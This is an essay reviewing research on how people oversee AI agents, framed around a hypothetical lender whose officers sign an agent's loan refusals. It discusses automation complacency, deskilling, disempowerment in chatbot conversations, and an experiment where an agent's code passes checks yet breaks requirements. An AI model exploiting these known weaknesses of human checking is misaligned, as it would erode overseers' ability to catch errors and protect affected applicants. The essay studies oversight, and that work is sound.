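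Individuals with AI produced proposals about as good as those of pairs without it. Without AI, technical staff leaned toward technical ideas and commercial staff toward commercial ones, while people with AI produced more balanced proposals whatever their background. People with AI also reported more positive emotions. The proposals improved mainly because the initial ideas were better, and human judgement remained useful for choosing among them.

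In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2026), the AI system was closer to a colleague. The researchers paired each of 2,234 people with either another person or an AI agent, and gave the pairs 40 minutes to make online advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could chat, write copy, choose or generate images, and do everything else a human partner could except submit the finished advertisement.

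Participants with an AI partner submitted 50% more advertisements per person. Independent raters liked their text more and their images slightly less. The advertisements were also more alike. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of them on the social media platform X, where they appeared almost five million times, and found no overall difference in performance between the two kinds of team.

The productivity figure measures output per person, not per team. The totals imply that a pair of people submitted between seven and eight advertisements, while one person with the agent submitted just under six, so the agent made up for only part of a second person's output. The experiment had no group of people working alone, so it can't show how much the agent added. It also used GPT-4o in October 2024, and current agents are far more capable.

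Participants with an AI partner also made 73% fewer direct edits to the text, sent 56% more messages, and left 58% of the writing to their partner, compared with 50% in human pairs. They were shifting from writing to directing, much as Anthropic's engineers have. Only they could submit the text, so they kept the formal decision. How much control they had in practice depends on how carefully they read the text before submitting it, which these figures don't measure.

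### Achievement: whether a person and an AI system do better than either alone

Showing that a person does better with AI than without it is a fairly weak test, because the AI system might do better still by itself. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did worse mainly on tasks that involved making decisions, and did better on tasks that involved creating something. It tended to outperform both when the person was better alone than the AI system, and to do worse than the AI system alone when the AI system was better.

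Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The same researchers have now repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), they report on 420 papers with 1,955 measured effects. They express the differences in standard deviations, adjusted for small samples:

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
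|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The two analyses share almost no studies, so the pattern looks robust. However, only 171 of the 1,955 effects come from experiments that also tested the AI system alone, and those experiments may not be typical. The second comparison also uses a slightly inflated baseline, because selecting whichever did better in each experiment captures some luck as well as skill. Humans checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process.

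If the agent is better than Ana, her corrections may make its decisions less accurate on average, so a lender could read the −0.35 as a reason to remove her. The lender should find out whether her changes tend to improve the decisions. But average accuracy does not measure whether she catches a rare unfair refusal that the agent would always miss.

A person and an AI system can do better than the average combination. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations did better on both comparisons when the two divided up the work, though they warn that other features of those experiments may explain this. Ana and the agent already divide up the work on difficult files. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) instead examines whether people improve when they find out how their decisions turned out. Such feedback would be difficult to provide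 in lending, where the results arrive late or never.

Combining people and AI models can also improve accuracy because the two tend to make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups were more accurate than either people or models alone for this reason. To benefit in the same way, the lender would need Ana's own opinion, which she is more likely to form before she reads the agent's draft than after.

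### Decision: disempowerment in real conversations

Ana could process more files, enjoy the work and still make decisions that she would reject if she understood them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this kind of problem in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They count a person as disempowered in a given situation to the degree that the person:

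1. has a false picture of the facts;
2. makes value judgements that don't reflect what they really care about;
3. acts against their own values.

By this definition, Ana was disempowered when she signed Carmen's refusal, even though she had full authority not to sign. She wrongly believed nothing was wrong and did something she would have considered unfair. Neither taking advice nor losing a skill is disempowering in itself. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation can still get where they want to go.

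A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, Claude might confirm a delusion, judge somebody's partner, or write a romantic message that the user seems to send unchanged. The researchers had a Claude model rate each relevant conversation as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and under 1% of those about software. Some conversations also showed signs that people had actually come to hold distorted beliefs (0.048%) or had acted against their values (0.018%). Some users regretted sending messages that Claude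 had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Those last two figures are probably too low, because people who regret something don't always return to tell the chatbot. The ratings are also rough. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The study covers only consumer use of one company's product, and two of its four authors work for that company.

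Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which users had actually adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Approval was well below average only when there were signs that users had acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own. Those signs often included regret.

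Users' approval is therefore a poor test of whether AI enlarges their agency, and training a system to win approval could make disempowering answers more common. The researchers tested this with a model of the kind companies use to score responses during training. They had a Claude model write 3,600 prompts and kept the 360 most likely to draw disempowering answers. Choosing the responses the scoring model rated highest did not much change how common such answers were.

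Lending is work, so the rates from personal conversations don't carry over directly. The low rate for software is not very reassuring either, because deciding who gets a home loan involves values in a way that most debugging doesn't. The lender could look for disempowerment by giving officers the full facts of a sample of past refusals and asking whether they would still sign them. This would be a much better measure than asking an officer like Ana whether she likes the agent. Ana presumably would not sign Carmen's refusal if she had the full facts.

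### The case that AI extends agency

Some philosophers would object that comparing what Ana can do with and without the agent draws the boundary of a person in the wrong place. In 1998, Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down a museum's address in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit the museum, he looks up the address instead of remembering it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does the same job as memory. By the same reasoning, a well-integrated AI system could be part of the person who uses it, and asking what Ana could do without it would be like testing Otto without his notebook.

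There are good reasons for this view. People have always acted through tools, records and other people, and we don't think glasses diminish a person's sight. With the agent, Ana can compare three years of bank statements in the time it used to take her to find them. The parent in Singapore could question clinicians on roughly equal terms. Gains like these increase what people can decide as well as what they achieve.

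But Clark and Chalmers set conditions for counting a resource as part of the mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and automatically trusts what is in it. They more tentatively added a fourth condition, that the contents are there because he consciously endorsed them at some point. The agent is available and easy to consult during office hours, but it fails the fourth condition because Ana never endorsed a rule against career breaks.

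The trust condition is more awkward because Ana is supposed to check the agent's drafts, and the better she does that, the less the agent resembles Otto's notebook. If she came to trust it as he trusts his notes, there would be a stronger case for calling it part of her mind, but nobody would be overseeing it. A defender of extended agency could reply that an extended agent could check itself, just as people sometimes question their own memories. Such self-checking may be enough for an address, which Otto can verify by walking there, but not for a judgment about a stranger whom Ana will never meet.

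Ana should probably let the agent extend her agency in some parts of the work and not in others. She can treat its arithmetic and document searches almost as her own, as long as someone tests them regularly, but she should treat its verdict as advice from somebody else.

It also matters whose agency the system extends. Otto wrote his own notebook, but the lender wrote the agent's instructions and can change them without telling Ana. She can find out whose agency it extends by asking for something the instructions don't mention, such as a phone call to Carmen about the two missing years. The agent is extending Ana's agency if it arranges the call and revises its assessment based on what Carmen says. If it keeps returning the same draft, it is extending the lender's agency, and Ana's only role is to sign.

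## How people lose sight of the purpose of their work, and what that does to oversight

Someone whose only role is to sign may stop seeing much point in the work. That can mean three different things, and the lender would need a different remedy for each:

- Loss of understanding: the person doesn't know what a task is for. The agent asks Ben to confirm that the dates on a payslip match those on a bank statement. Nobody has told him that the point is to catch forgeries, so he confirms the dates and ignores the misspelt name of the employer.
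- Loss of concern: the person knows what the task is for but no longer cares. Ana used to enjoy finding a way to lend to someone with an unusual work history. After a year of signing drafts, she mostly wants to get through the pile.
- Loss of impact: the person understands and cares, but no longer sees their own part as making a difference. Ben has objected to 30 refusals of seasonal workers, and the agent's drafts look the same as ever.

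These losses can occur separately. Kira is alienated in Baker and Ebling's sense even though she still cares about the students. Research on psychological empowerment also treats meaning and impact as separate, according to *Perceived Generative AI Complementarity in Relation to Job Engagement and Job Embeddedness*. Loss of impact is unusual because the person who feels it may be right. If Ana votes alongside two copies of one model, she has good reason to think her vote changes nothing.

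### Motivation after working with AI

In 2025, Suqing Wu and colleagues published four experiments in *Scientific Reports* in which more than 3,500 participants did ordinary office tasks, such as drafting an email or reviewing a subordinate's performance. According to *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (Braun, 2025), some participants used ChatGPT for one task and then did another without it, while others did both without AI.

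The researchers summarise their results in *Research*, the American Association for Physician Leadership's reprint of their Harvard Business Review article. Performance reviews written with AI were longer, more analytical and more helpful in tone. But when people moved on to a different task without AI, their intrinsic motivation (wanting to do something for its own sake) fell by an average of 11%, and their boredom rose by 20%. People who had worked without AI throughout stayed about the same. People's sense of control, by contrast, fell while they worked with AI and recovered once they worked alone.

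These experiments are often only indirectly relevant to oversight, because they measured motivation on the task people did after working with AI. In the lending office, that would be the phone call Ana makes to an employer after signing twenty drafts, not the signing itself.

Intrinsic motivation also differs from concern for the purpose of the work. A bored officer can still think that fair lending matters. Similarly, *Validating the AIM–N*, a study of students, found that those who used AI more for their coursework were more likely to find tasks pointless (a standardised effect of about 0.30) but did not value learning significantly less. The study was correlational, so perhaps students who already found their coursework pointless were quicker to hand it to AI.

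### What people report when AI does most of the work

Programmers have reported a loss of understanding more clearly than a loss of concern. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software*, Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026) asked 48 people, mostly professional software engineers, to rate 26 statements from 1 to 5, once for programming with AI and once for programming without it.

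| Statement | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| I lose track of what a piece of code is supposed to do | 2.85 | 3.73 |
| I have control over the code design and architecture | 4.54 | 3.38 |
| I write code for tasks that feel pointless or disconnected | 2.54 | 2.94 |
| I solve problems that directly matter to users or to a project | 4.31 | 4.00 |

The differences are statistically significant in the first two rows but not in the last two, though the sample was too small to rule out a change there. Across all the statements, the gap was much larger among people with at least five years' experience. If lending is similar, the officers best able to spot a bad draft may also be the ones who miss the old work most.

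In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) tested a role close to Ana's. They had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI, then another the next day with ChatGPT 3.5. On the second day, one group could only accept or reject what ChatGPT produced, from the initial idea to the final edit. The other groups either supplied the idea and outline themselves or worked with ChatGPT throughout.

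In the group that could only confirm, students' ratings of the process's flexibility fell from 5.10 to 4.31 out of 7, but this fall was not significantly larger than the change in the other groups. These students also expressed less pride in their stories than the others, and one felt "super removed from the content". Hosanagar and Ahn suggest that confirming may suit routine tasks that nobody finds satisfying. Much of the work on a loan file fits that description, but deciding whether to trust an applicant with an odd work history does not.

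People's sense of ownership seems to depend more on who leads the work than on who does the labour. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe one task done with AI that felt like theirs and one that didn't. People tended to disown work they had merely approved. One wrote, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." Only 42% said they could definitely have done the task that felt like theirs without AI, compared with 63% for the task that didn't. Two people felt great ownership of illustrations they could never have drawn, because the vision was theirs. The survey had 52 complete responses, largely from heavy users of AI, so it is better for suggesting explanations than for estimating how common they are.

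Giving people choices may not be enough to make them feel that their work is their own. In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), people who prepared an analysis with AI felt about as much control over their decisions as people who worked without it, but less ownership. Ownership was lowest when people chose the questions and the AI wrote most of the answers.

### Three months of real oversight

All of these people were making something, whereas the eight university tutors in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) were overseeing an AI learning assistant as part of their job. For three months, they read anonymised conversations between the assistant and 159 statistics students, and wrote feedback on at least five conversations a week. The researchers sat in on twelve weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

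The tutors found the workload tolerable and had a good deal of freedom in how they did it. They complained that the task was repetitive, that they had little connection with the students or each other, and that they couldn't tell whether their feedback made any difference. Faas and colleagues then redesigned the interface. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to read made the work more stimulating, and a feature for sharing with other tutors gave them a sense of community, but they still doubted whether their feedback made a difference.

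This doubt was reasonable, because the team used the feedback to update the assistant only once. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before it affected students. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface can't make up for a missing connection between what overseers do and what the system does next. A study of eight tutors on one course is weak evidence for a general rule, but the same explanation would apply to Ben and his 30 objections.

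Oversight can be tiring as well as dull. In a survey by the consulting firm BCG, workers whose use of AI required more oversight reported 14% more mental effort and 12% more mental fatigue (Fortune, 2026). The same research suggests that AI can relieve emotional exhaustion when it takes over repetitive tasks (BCG, *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*). Whether AI improves Ana's day may therefore depend on whether it takes over her filing or the work that requires her judgement.

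There is some reason to expect AI to take over work that involves judgement. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 202 workers rate 171 tasks from their own occupations. Workers associated the tasks AI was more likely to affect with creativity, happiness and freedom, and those it was less likely to affect with relationships and meeting people. The researchers estimated AI's likely effect from patents, so the study doesn't show that anyone's job has become less enjoyable.

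Other researchers have found that AI makes work more meaningful. *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age* links working with AI to greater engagement, partly because employees found their work more meaningful. A review in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* reports that people find work with AI more meaningful when they interact with the system directly, take part in decisions and remain accountable for the results. Ana does all three on difficult files, but on routine files she does little beyond remaining accountable.

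### The person on call

In some arrangements, the person does even less than sign off. Bhatt's essay in the magazine Noema, *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World*, describes AI agents that run a task and call on people only for an observation or a confirmation. For example, an AI agent handling an insurance claim asks a driver to photograph a dented car, then carries on with the claim. Bhatt describes people in this role as "less in the loop and more on call". A clinician whom the agent asks only whether a patient has a fever is supplying a reading, without the authority exercised by a clinician who signs off on the treatment plan.

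Suppose the lending agent worked like this, and asked Ben to phone Carmen, the applicant who had left work to look after her father.

| | Supervising the agent | On call for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides when to look | The officer | The agent |
| What the officer sees | The whole file | One question |
| What the answer can change | The verdict, or whether the agent continues | One input to the verdict |
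| The call to Carmen | "Why were you out of work?" | "Can you confirm that you were out of work for two years?" |

Carmen says yes, Ben records it, and the agent refuses the loan. Ben has answered accurately and spoken to the applicant, which Ana never did, but he has not exercised any oversight. The design of his role causes this loss of understanding, because the agent doesn't need him to know why it is asking.

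The usual terms can obscure this. Faas and colleagues use a distinction from Baum and Laux, in which a person "in the loop" makes a necessary contribution to the output, while a person "on the loop" stands outside the process and can change or stop it. Ben is in the loop because the agent can't finish without his answer. So is Ana when she has to sign every file. On this account, routinely approving everything provides no oversight.

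Being on call can also carry a legal risk. Bhatt argues that developers use human confirmations to protect themselves. In one example, an agent ranks job candidates, and the manager who approves its top choice faces the discrimination claim. Ben's "yes" could likewise appear in the lender's records as proof that a human had verified Carmen's employment history.

Bhatt's essay argues largely from examples, and one of them, RentAHuman, is less advanced than it sounds. RentAHuman is a website that promises to let AI agents hire people for physical tasks. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) examined 779 task listings from May 2026, all but one from that site. About half (48.5%) required someone to act in the physical world, but 676 were labelled as posted by a human and only 72 as posted by an agent or bot. The labels may be wrong, and more than half of the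 listings had already been cancelled. In any case, a company can put its own staff on call without using a marketplace.

### From lost purpose to weak oversight

An overseer needs a standard to judge by, a reason to make the effort, and a willingness to accept the consequences of saying no. Losing sight of the work's purpose could undermine any of these, but the evidence is much better for some of these effects than for others.

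The claim that understanding the purpose of a task gives people a standard for judging the work rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. Someone checking documents can confirm that two dates match without knowing why they should, but can't recognise a forgery that nobody described to them. One experiment suggests that understanding the purpose matters less for simple tasks. In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012), online workers marked cells in medical images. Telling them that they were helping researchers identify tumour cells, rather than marking "objects of interest", had no clear effect on their accuracy. The instructions already told them what to look for, which wouldn't be fully possible for a task like reviewing loan refusals, because no instructions could list every way in which a refusal might be unfair.

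The same experiment also tested whether people put in less effort when they think their work will have no impact. The researchers gave another group no explanation and also told them that their markings would be thrown away. That group found about 7% fewer of the cells. The effect is modest, and it might be smaller in an office, because loan officers have careers and reputations that online workers don't. It might also be larger after a year than after an hour.

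Feelings of responsibility may also affect oversight. *The New Social Image* (2026) found that people felt less accountable when a highly competent AI system took more of the initiative, but this doesn't show that they checked the system's work less.

Greater effort seems to go with catching more errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people working with AI agents, those who noticed a defect tended to spend longer on the task. But noticing a defect also gives people a reason to spend longer, so the extra time may partly be a result of noticing it. Effort can also be ineffective. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave people 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every grade and found this ineffective and frustrating. Complacency can also weaken checking,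 even among people who understand its purpose.

The claim that people who lose sight of their work's purpose are less likely to object rests almost entirely on argument. If Ana spends 20 minutes challenging one refusal, about four other files have to wait, and her manager will notice the queue before noticing the refusal. She is more likely to challenge it anyway if she cares about the applicant and expects the challenge to work. The nearest evidence is an anecdote from Wei and colleagues about a lecturer who clearly saw that an AI experiment had failed but would not tell coworkers because they "are in love with AI".

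None of these studies tracks the same overseers from losing sight of their purpose to missing errors. This link is plausible, and some philosophers hold that overseers need fitting intentions to be effective, but the 7% is not an estimate of how many bad loans an office will miss.

### Can an indifferent person check well?

Auditors seem to be a counterexample. An auditor may have no interest in biscuits and still notice that money is missing from a biscuit company's accounts. An auditor who badly wanted the company to succeed would do the job worse.

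This is a good objection to the idea that overseers must love the work they oversee. But the auditor is detached only from the client's business. A good auditor knows what the audit is for, wants the accounts to be right, and can refuse to approve them. Ana could be just as indifferent to the lender's profits and still oversee the agent well, if she knew what an unfair refusal looked like and could do something about it.

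The example also shows that other things can do some of the work of personal attachment:

- Pay can replace enjoyment. Few people would check payslips for fun, and a salary is a perfectly good reason to do it. But the people marking cells were working for money too, and still did worse when they knew that their work would be thrown away. A bonus might even do harm, because the lender can easily count signed files but can't count the unfair refusals that officers miss.
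- Duty can replace interest in the task. Ana may be sick of loan files and still believe that she owes every applicant a fair reading. It doesn't tell her what to look for, though, and it may become a burden if she can't act on it. One developer in *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026) complained of remaining responsible for code while having "way less control over it".
- Professional norms can supply a standard, and they can make it cheaper to say no. When an auditor refuses to approve the accounts, other auditors regard that as part of the job. If Ana sends back ten drafts in a morning, her colleagues may just think she is slow. Norms are weakest on cases that nobody foresaw, and a lending code that never mentions carers would not have helped Carmen much.

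None of these can replace impact. A bonus or a code of conduct may get Ben to write better objections, but if the agent's instructions stay the same whatever he writes, seasonal workers will keep getting the same refusals.

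## How checking fails through automation complacency

Suppose Ben's objections start to change the agent's instructions. He now understands the work, cares about it and influences it. He may still stop checking properly because the agent is usually right.

Suppose 2% of the AI's drafts are wrong. Even if Ben checks every file perfectly, he finds nothing in 49 out of 50, so most of his checking feels like a waste of time. One busy afternoon he skims a few files, and nothing bad happens. Nearly all of them would have turned out the same if he had read every page, and he may not hear for years about any that wouldn't have. He hears much sooner about unanswered calls and a growing queue, so he skims a few more the next day.

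This is automation complacency. It is usually sensible to stop watching things that go well and attend to things that don't, so the word "complacency" is a little unfair in suggesting a character flaw. The habit fails here because a bad draft looks much like a good one until somebody reads it. The problem also gets worse as the agent improves. If only 0.2% of drafts were wrong, Ben would have to check about 500 files, or a week's work, to find one mistake.

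### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency is easy to confuse with automation bias. Ben is complacent if he never opens a payslip. Ana shows automation bias if she reads a payslip that contradicts the agent's verdict but signs anyway because she assumes the agent took it into account.

Researchers mostly studied complacency and automation bias separately until Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). In their account, complacency appears when people have several things to do at once, and the tasks they do by hand compete for attention with the one the machine is doing. They argue that automation bias also depends partly on attention, because a person can look straight at a piece of evidence without taking it in, so what looks like a mistake in weighing evidence may partly be a failure to notice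 it. They found both problems in experts as well as novices.

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the system fails to flag a problem and the person misses it too, as when the agent and Ben both overlook a forged payslip. In an error of commission, the person follows a bad recommendation, as when Ana signed Carmen's refusal.

The distinction matters when the lender monitors its officers. A log of which documents each officer opened would show that Ben never opened the payslip, but it would show no problem with Ana's work, because she did open it.

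### From control rooms to flight simulators

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes two underlying problems. Engineers automate a process because they think its human operators are unreliable, then ask the same operators to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Automating the routine work also takes away the experience operators need to take over well. The lending office has both problems. Ana's job is to catch the mistakes of a system that the lender adopted partly because it makes fewer mistakes than she does, and every month she assesses fewer applications from scratch.

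Ten years later, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. In the study, 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. Participants were supposed to notice the malfunctions that the routine missed.

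For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than the others. But when participants only had to monitor the systems, they caught failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the routine was.

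That last result is good evidence for the attentional account, because the same kind of automation did no harm when nothing else competed for attention. Giving Ana fewer other tasks, as the result suggests, might still not have helped her with Carmen's file. A simulator malfunction is visible to anyone looking at the display, but Ana could have given the file her full attention for 4.8 minutes and still seen nothing wrong, because the draft didn't say why Carmen had stopped working. Two hours in a simulator is also a short time compared with a year of loan files.

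The comparison between the groups is harder to apply. The agent could be wrong on 2% of files every week of the year, which resembles the steady condition. The experiment suggests that Ana would notice more if the agent performed worse on alternate mornings, but the lender shouldn't make it worse just to keep her alert.

### Programmers who thought they had checked

*Looks Fine to Me* matches the lending office much more closely, because its participants had to judge finished work that an AI agent had done for them. The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Most of what they heard fits Ben's story. People checked less when they were in a hurry, when the stakes were low, and when the system had been doing well. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one said.

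The interviewees differed on whether they noticed this happening. One knew when they had stopped checking, and called it a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Another said that on a busy day, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." A third kept trusting an AI system until it cited an article that didn't exist.

For the main experiment, the researchers gave 36 people with at least basic knowledge of the programming language Python six short tasks each. In every task, a coding agent wrote a function, and the participant could read the code, run it, edit it and question the agent before handing it over. The agent's work came in three versions, and each participant got two tasks of each:

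- Correct code, which passed a set of automatic checks.
- A silent defect, which also passed the checks but broke one of the task's requirements.
- A visible failure, which failed the checks and came with a comment pointing out the problem.

The instructions stated that the checks covered only basic functions, so participants had no reason to treat a pass as proof that the code was correct. After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had actually done, then completed three more.

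They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a usable result, or 39%.

| Participants or tasks | Silent defects fixed |
|---|---|
| Beginners in Python (6 people) | 16.7% |
| Intermediate (23 people) | 39.1% |
| Advanced (7 people) | 57.1% |
| First round, everyone | 27.8% |
| Second round, everyone | 51.4% |

The first and third figures are rough because they come from only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but it would be surprising if knowing the language didn't help. But people who often handed multi-step tasks to AI were not measurably more thorough or better at finding defects than people who rarely did. For the lender, this suggests that Ana's years of assessing loans matter more than her months of working with the agent.

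Participants' confidence was nearly useless as a sign that they had missed a defect. After 34 of the 43 tasks in which they missed one (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They found more defects after seeing their results halfway through, but their confidence became no more accurate.

Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked each piece of work, and these ratings were slightly more informative. The sixteen who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the work where they caught it. Comparing ratings between people revealed little, because people use such scales differently. So a manager who asks Ana whether she is confident in a decision will probably learn nothing, but might learn something by asking whether she checked this file more carefully than usual.

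The study is most useful for showing where checking failed. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the compulsory checks, but in 23 cases the extra checks were generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, which involved adding up a customer's charges, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the example again might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero.

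In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant. That is close to automation bias, though they may have misread the output rather than deferred to the agent.

Many participants made an effort but checked the wrong thing, so much of this isn't complacency in the strict sense. Ana could make the same mistake by carefully confirming every date on Carmen's file without asking what happened in the two missing years. Telling her to be more vigilant would only lead to more checking of dates.

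The experiment also can't show how complacency builds up over a long run of good work, because the agent got four of the six tasks wrong. If participants trusted it too much, they must have brought some of that trust with them or decided that the tasks weren't worth the trouble (one said the tasks "felt low stakes"). People would have much more reason to stop checking an agent that is right 98% of the time, but they would also have more reason to keep checking in a real job, and I don't know which effect is larger. The rate also ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so the 39% figure depends heavily on which defects the experiment used.

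The researchers looked for a short-term version of the effect. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The researchers call this result suggestive. If it holds, a single piece of good work is enough to make people less vigilant, and Ana receives good work all day. But the 11 cases came from only six people, and over the whole experiment participants were no better at finding silent defects after a visible failure than before one (40% against 39%).

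Tracking officers' activity might not help the lender much either. Participants who fixed a silent defect spent about 62% of their time on the task not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. They were presumably reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably separate the two groups. If the lender took keystrokes as a sign of diligence, it would be rewarding the officers more likely to miss errors.

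### Whether people lose the skill to check

If catching silent defects takes expertise, Bainbridge's other irony is more worrying, because an officer who has lost the skill can't recover it by paying attention. The best-known recent evidence of this loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works.

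Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The centres then used the system on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

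Before they had the AI system, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). After it was introduced, the rate on days when the system was off was 22.4% (145 of 648). The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

This result is striking, but there are several reasons not to rely on it too heavily. Nobody assigned doctors at random to work with or without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no data on withdrawal time, which is roughly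 how long the doctor spends looking. This omission matters because the doctors had just become much busier.

In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the colonoscopies they did with AI, which is lower than the 28.4% they found before they had AI at all. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI, because the doctors in them had become worse at working without it. That is possible, but since detection was somewhat lower even with AI, different patients or more hurried doctors seem at least as good an explanation. The centres with the highest initial detection rates also fell the furthest, as one would expect if some of those rates had been high by chance. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before.

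Even if AI did cause the fall, the reason may be complacency that persisted without the AI, rather than "deskilling". Someone with 27 years of practice is unlikely to lose the ability to recognise an adenoma in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without AI. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI assistance. If this explains the fall, the doctors had formed a habit of looking less closely and kept it when they worked without AI. That habit ought to be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

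*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in this study and no other, and calls it an early signal. A newer study points the other way. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. (Yuichi Mori worked on the Polish study too, so this is not a case of rival camps.) They counted how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

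| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. This study also has weaknesses, because Pedersen and colleagues did not randomise the order of the phases and three of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last one. Still, the researchers planned the study in advance, and it included 1,521 colonoscopies done without AI after exposure to it, more than twice the Polish study's 648. Deskilling after a few months of AI is therefore unproven.

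The Norwegian result is only mildly reassuring for the lender, though. A doctor using AI still steers the camera and examines the bowel, while the system only marks spots on the screen. Ana no longer gathers the documents or writes the assessment, so she is giving up much more of the work than the doctors did. Neither study shows what happens to someone who works this way for ten years.

### Selective supervision or complacency

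People who check less may also check better. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's coding agent, Claude Code, provides the strongest evidence for this. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it about 750 times.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise, from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. Without the data on interruptions, the drop in step-by-step approval would look like complacency.

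This is a sensible way to supervise, and some users probably do it, but the figures don't establish that. Users who have turned approvals off can no longer stop Claude by refusing an action, so they have to interrupt it instead. Interruptions could therefore rise even if people were stopping Claude less often overall. The averages also don't show that the people who auto-approve are the people who interrupt. And many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. In Anthropic's classification, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when the user had already got enough help.

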